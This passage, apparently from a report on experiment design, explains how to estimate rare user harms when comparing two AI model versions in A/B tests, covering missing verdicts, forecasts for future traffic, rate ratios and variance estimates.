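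Missing verdicts are much more serious for estimating rare harms. For example, users may be more likely to delete distressing conversations. If 0.1% of conversations have no verdict, that is 100 per 100,000, or five times the new version's harm rate, and all of them could be harmful. The developer should therefore compare how often verdicts are missing under each version and, where the conversations still exist, have reviewers examine a random sample of those without verdicts.

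Some harms may appear only after the experiment ends. *Adaptive experiments with observational data* (2026) studies experiments in which researchers never observe the long-term outcome and infer it from short-term outcomes and separate observational data. A developer might use early signs of emotional reliance to predict later harm this way. The prediction would fail if the new version changed the relationship between those early signs and later harm.

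### From the observed conversations to future traffic

Decisions to stop an experiment and to release a version depend on different quantities. Liang and Bojinov estimate the effect on the people in the experiment, because a manager should stop when the harm to those people is too high. A release decision depends on the harm the version would cause in future traffic. Lindon and Kallus warn that declaring one version better in the long run requires strong assumptions about how conditions may change.

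In the two-day example, the new version causes 16 excess harms per 100,000 conversations on the first day and 4 on the second, so the average of 10 applies to a period when half the days are unusually risky. If only one day in ten is like the first, the average falls to 5.2. For a service with ten million conversations a day, that means 520 excess harms a day instead of 1,000. The developer can adjust for this by estimating the difference within each kind of traffic and weighting the results by the expected future mix.

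The rate ratio may carry over better, since it is 2 on both days. Multiplying the expected future baseline rate by the ratio gives a forecast of the new version's rate. This works only if the ratio stays stable, but the ratio may change if users come to depend on the new version or learn to use it differently.

Short experiments also overrepresent frequent users when the developer measures harm per user. If half of all users visit daily and half visit once a week, about 88% of the people in a one-day experiment will be daily users. Liang and Bojinov cite cases at LinkedIn and Microsoft in which users in experiments differed from the wider user base. Running the experiment for several whole weeks reduces this problem.

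The standard error also depends on whether the estimate is for the conversations tested or for future traffic of the same kind. With a million conversations split equally between the two versions, and if the versions would do harm in entirely different conversations, it is 1.7 per 100,000 for the conversations tested and 2.45 for future traffic. Nobody can observe what both versions would have done in the same conversation, so the usual cautious formula gives 2.45 in either case. The variance estimate for Clip-OGD is less cautious, and for future traffic it is about 3% too low when the new version is twice as harmful as the old one and 27% too low when it is ten times as harmful.

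Weighting cannot make up for traffic that the experiment left out. If the developer withheld the new version from high-risk conversations, a forecast for a full release must rely on replay or a further experiment.
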